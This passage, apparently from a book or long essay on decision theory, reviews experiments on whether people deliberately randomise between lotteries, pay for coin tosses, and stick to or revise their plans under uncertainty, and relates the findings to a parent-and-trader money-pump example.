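The parent likes to toss a coin, and a trader can exploit her if she then abandons the result. Economists have tested whether ordinary people choose to toss a coin and whether they abandon the result. Their experiments can show how common these choices are, but not whether they are rational, because a preference can be reasonable or mistaken however many people share it.

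### Answering the same question three times

People often change their answers when an experimenter repeats a question. A preference for mixing could explain this, but so could several other hypotheses, and the different explanations lead to different predictions.

| Why she might vary her answers | Varies them even when the repeats come in a row | Pays for a coin toss | Sometimes accepts a dominated lottery |
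|---|---|---|---|
| She prefers a mixture | Yes | Yes, if it is cheap enough | No |
| Her tastes drift | No, if they hold still for a minute | No | No |
| She makes mistakes | No, if she just repeats her first answer | Only by mistake | Yes |
| She is indifferent | Possibly | No | No |
| She wants to avoid responsibility | Possibly | Yes | Possibly |
| She is guessing which answer will win | Yes | Possibly | Yes |

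Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked 80 students in Los Angeles ten questions, each a choice between two lotteries. In the first part, each question came up four times, scattered among the others. Later, the students answered seven of the questions three times in a row, knowing in advance that each would be repeated. Students were paid for one randomly chosen round, so a student who varied her answers to a question gave herself a mixture of its two lotteries.

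Four of the questions were hard, meaning that neither lottery was obviously better. One was a choice between a lottery with a 75% chance of $1.90 and a 25% chance of $3.85, and a lottery with an even chance of $0.80 or $4.70. When the repeats were scattered, 90% of the students changed their answer to at least one question. When the repeats came in a row, 71% still did, almost always on the hard questions. Another 23% changed answers only when the repeats were scattered, which fits drifting tastes or occasional mistakes, and 6% never changed an answer.

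The students seem to have varied their answers on purpose. When a hard question was asked three times in a row, they took a median of 7 seconds over the first answer and 2 seconds over each of the next two, about as long as it takes to move the mouse. Two coders agreed on how to classify the written explanations of 52 students who varied these answers. Of those students, 41 described a deliberate choice and one reported being indifferent. In a follow-up with 26 Caltech students and stakes ten times as high, half still varied their answers.

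People can deliberately vary their answers without having a V that favours mixtures. One student wrote, "I wanted to increase my chances of getting more tokens with varied options." But varying answers doesn't increase those chances when only one round counts. The student may have been probability matching, which is a familiar mistake. Suppose each round's card is red with probability 0.7, and someone wins a prize for guessing its colour. She wins 70% of the time if she always guesses red, but only 58% if she guesses red on 70% of the rounds.

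Agranov and Ortoleva also acknowledge that their test assumes a person's tastes stay the same from one question to the next. If tastes can change within seconds, random utility could explain the answers too. According to cautious expected utility, people who randomise should also tend to make Allais's choices. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.22. Only a quarter of the students made such choices, though others might have made them for different prizes.

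Two replications found less variation when the repeats came in a row, but still a lot. Adamo and Coricelli, in *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, report that 84% of participants varied their answers when the repeats were scattered and 65% when they came in a row. They also tracked participants' mouse movements. When the repeats came in a row, the mouse's path to the chosen lottery became much straighter after the first answer, as if the person had already decided what to do next, but it stayed about as curved when the repeats were scattered. Some of the variation is probably error, because 24% of participants varied their answers to scattered repeats of questions in which one lottery dominated the other.

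Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, repeated the experiment with 109 students in Rome and a different set of lotteries. They counted how often an answer differed from the student's first answer to the same question. On hard questions, the rate fell from 38% when the repeats were scattered to 27% when they came in a row. On easy questions, it fell from 34% to 20%. Students who had varied their answer to a question when the repeats were scattered had about a 34% chance of varying it again when the repeats came in a row, compared with 19% for students who hadn't.

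Manghi and colleagues treat the drop as noise and what remains as mostly deliberate. They say people switch when the lottery with the better chance of the top prize is worse in some other way, because people occasionally want to try for that prize. The researchers attribute this to people's attention moving between the lotteries' features, which sounds at least as much like drifting tastes as like a stable preference for a mixture.

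### Asking for the coin

Experimenters can also offer the toss directly. In one of the four scattered repeats, Agranov and Ortoleva let the students pay one token, worth five cents, to have the computer toss a fair coin between the two lotteries. Of the students, 29% paid at least once. An indifferent person has no reason to pay, and neither does an expected-utility maximiser whose tastes drift, because she has a definite taste whenever she answers. However, 4% of the students paid for a toss when one lottery dominated the other, so a few of the payments must have had some other cause.

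Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker (2018), in *Flipping a coin*, suggest that people may use a coin to avoid making a decision. In their laboratory experiments, 28% of participants chose differently when they faced the same choice twice, and 53% used a free coin toss, according to a survey by Agranov and Ortoleva (2022), *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*.

The field evidence comes from Germany's clearing house for university admissions. Applicants had to submit several rankings of universities at once, only one of which would count. Even where there was no strategic reason to do so, 14% submitted rankings that contradicted each other. This had the same effect as tossing a coin over where to study, and Dwenger and colleagues find that it substantially affected who went where. Admissions data can't show why applicants did this, and some may simply have been careless.

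An earlier version of the study by Dwenger and colleagues reports that participants often chose a stochastically dominated lottery. Someone who dislikes being responsible for a result might accept a slightly worse lottery to avoid choosing. The parent would never do this, because she wants the toss only for the chances it gives the children.

An experiment at the University of York compared four explanations directly. Its 77 participants worked through 72 tables of choices between a lottery and various sure amounts. They could also answer "I am not sure what to choose", in which case a coin toss decided. They gave this answer in only 6% of their decisions, though 47 of them used it at least once. For each participant, the experimenter asked which explanation fitted best:

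- she has a preference for mixing, together with an attitude to risk that varies from question to question;
- she knows what she wants but sometimes presses the wrong button;
- she can't tell two options apart unless the difference between them exceeds some threshold;
- she gets some extra satisfaction from leaving the decision to the coin.

The threshold explanation fitted 38 participants best, and the preference for mixing fitted 33 best. The comparison depends on the formulas used for each explanation, and both of these leading explanations predict a toss when the options are close. But they have different consequences for the trader. Someone who can't tell two lotteries apart has no reason to give anything up for a toss between them, so the trader can't use her liking for the toss to take her endowment.

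How the option to randomise is labelled probably matters as well. In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva let people toss a coin in any row of a similar table without having to say that they were unsure, and most people did so in most questions. One table offered an even chance of $20 or nothing against a sure amount. On average, people wanted to randomise whenever the sure amount was between $5.30 and $12. An expected-utility maximiser is indifferent at only one amount, so ordinary indifference can't explain a range that wide, but difficulty comparing the options might.

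### Randomising over what other people get

Several experiments resemble the parent's situation more closely. The 2022 survey describes one by Alvaro Sandroni, Sandra Ludwig and Philipp Kircher in which participants could take €7.50 and leave another person nothing, give both €5, or toss a coin. About a third tossed the coin, but only 6% did when choosing between money and a mug for themselves. In another, Bin Miao and Songfa Zhong let participants choose any mixture of two ways to divide money between people, and about half chose a mixture rather than one of the two outright.

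In a follow-up to their main experiment, Agranov and Ortoleva asked 57 students to choose three times in a row between $13 for each of three people and an unequal division. The unequal division gave the student $17, one of the others $27 and the last person $1. Forty-two percent of the students varied their answers.

These results suggest that people are more likely to prefer a coin toss when other people are involved, but don't establish that fairness is the reason. A participant who wants the €7.50 but feels guilty about taking it can toss the coin to feel less responsible for the outcome. The mother in Machina's example has no such conflict, because neither allocation of the treat benefits her.

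### Offering people their own mixture

If someone builds a mixture because she prefers it to both of the lotteries in it, she should also choose it over either one. Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, tested this online with 900 people. Participants first gave each of two lotteries whatever weight they liked, then did the same with one of those lotteries and the mixture they had built.

The parent would pass the test. She would build a fair toss between A = (0.9, 0.1) and B = (0.1, 0.9), and then give the toss all the weight when the alternative was A. Someone who prefers one lottery but answers with some noise should behave differently. If they gave a lottery 70% of the weight in the first part, they presumably prefer it to the other one, so they should also prefer it to the mixture and give it more than half the weight in the second part.

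About half of the answers in the first part put all the weight on one lottery. Among the answers that mixed lotteries, between 75% and 80% fitted the noisy pattern, and fewer than 15% fitted a preference for mixing. To fit that preference, a person had to give her own mixture at least 90% of the weight. With eleven weights to choose from, someone answering at random would do this about 18% of the time.

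The test is strict because V is nearly flat around the best mixture. If the parent carelessly gave A 20% of the weight in the second part, she would fail the test, although the error would be equivalent to a loss of less than 0.01 for each child. Some people with a genuine preference for mixing may have failed this way, but their near misses wouldn't explain why so many answers fitted the noisy pattern.

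Adeney also mentions an experiment in which people could mix a larger and a smaller sum of money. More than 70% of their mixtures gave the smaller sum some chance. No preference that respects dominance allows this, so people apparently spread their choices partly out of habit or confusion. The share of people who resemble the parent could therefore be much smaller than the 71% in Los Angeles who varied their consecutive answers.

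### Which step fails when people revise a plan

Experiments on revising plans mostly use Allais-type choices instead of coin tosses. In the common ratio effect, people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000 but switch once both chances are a quarter as large. The second choice is the first one preceded by a 75% risk of getting nothing, so an experimenter can turn one into the other in stages:

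1. The subject faces the 75% risk and, if she survives it, chooses between $3,000 and the 80% chance of $4,000. By separability, she should choose as she would if there had been no earlier risk.
2. She faces the same risk but must commit herself before it resolves. By a principle called timing independence, this shouldn't change her choice.
3. The experimenter merges the two draws into one. By reduction, this shouldn't matter either.

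If her choice differs between the original question and the last version, at least one of these principles has failed. In *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998) used four principles to divide up the effect and found that timing independence fails. People's commitments before a draw therefore differ from their choices after it, and the trader exploits this gap. Machina's and McClennen's agents would both carry out their plans, so neither describes these subjects well. Machina and McClennen could still be right about how such a person ought to choose.

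Experimenters often ask many questions and pay for one at random, which turns the session into a compound lottery. A subject with non-linear preferences might then answer a question differently than if it were the only one. To take her answers at face value, the experimenter must assume something like separability, which is one of the principles in dispute. Cubitt and colleagues used real money without assuming any of these principles.

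*Dynamic Choice and Timing-Independence* compared people's preferences over three strategically equivalent problems and came to a similar conclusion, that timing independence is an inappropriate assumption. Some participants may prefer one timing to another because they care when they learn the result, which needn't mean that they would abandon a plan.

It is also doubtful that people reduce compound lotteries to their overall probabilities. Agranov and Ortoleva offered students two investments with the same 50% chance of success, one of which depended on a compound lottery. Although reduction implies treating the two alike, 43% of the students invested less in the compound one. *When Allais meets Ulysses* tested dynamic consistency, separability and reduction on the same people and found that violations of reduction depend heavily on how large the probabilities are.

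Evidence on separability is hard to get outside the laboratory. An analysis of the television game *Deal or No Deal* suggests that contestants' willingness to take risks depends on their earlier luck. But contestants with different luck also face different choices, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of luck. Even a comparison that did would not show why separability fails. Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2005) note in *Are bygones bygones?* that the cause may be how people feel when they take risks. Someone elated at having survived the first draw might choose differently without reasoning as Machina's mother does.

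### Naive, resolute and sophisticated subjects

An experimenter who only watches the last decision can't tell a naive parent from a sophisticated one. Either would accept M = (0.31, 0.31) if she held A and the trader offered it. To separate them, the experimenter can ask beforehand how much each parent values the whole sequence. The naive and resolute parents would both value the toss followed by the offer at 0.5 per child, though only the resolute one would be right. The sophisticated parent would value it at 0.31.

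Hey and Lotito (2007), in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, collected data on both decisions and valuations. Most of their subjects were naive or resolute, with naive slightly more common, and very few were sophisticated. If people who like mixing are similar, the trader's first scheme would work on many of them and fail on many others, and hardly anyone would avoid it by keeping K. But someone can be naive about Allais-type choices without wanting to toss coins, so we can't infer from these proportions how many people the trader could exploit.

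Later experiments use simpler tasks. Hey and Panaccione (2009), in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, have subjects make two decisions with a chance event between them, and treat myopic and naive people as separate types. Caferra, Hey and colleagues, in *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, ask people to divide a sum of money twice without knowing the probabilities, and include expected-utility maximisers as a type. This type matters for any count of resolute people, because an expected-utility maximiser also keeps to her plan, but only since she never wants to change it.

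### After the coin has landed

In a field experiment that the 2022 survey describes, Steven Levitt offered people a coin toss to settle difficult decisions in their lives, and they tended to follow the result. However, nobody offered them a deal to go against it, and people who leave a major decision to a coin may not have a strong preference between the options.

Marina Agranov, Paul Healy and Kirby Nielsen came closer to testing what people do once part of the uncertainty is resolved. Their subjects made the same choice up to 20 times, and in some treatments they learned after each choice whether it was the one that would count. By the tenth choice, a subject knew that the first nine no longer mattered. On questions where neither option dominated, this feedback didn't significantly reduce how much people varied their answers. They may have been following a plan made at the start or making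 a new one for the remaining choices.

None of these experiments makes a replacement offer to someone who has just randomised. Adeney lets people exchange part of a lottery for a mixture, but only before any draw. A direct test would find people who value a coin toss between two lotteries more than either lottery, and sell them the toss. After the toss, the experimenter would offer to buy the lottery they now held for more than it was worth to them but less than they had paid. A second group would receive the same lotteries and the same offer without a toss. If the people who had tossed the coin sold less often, that would suggest the finished draw still mattered to them.
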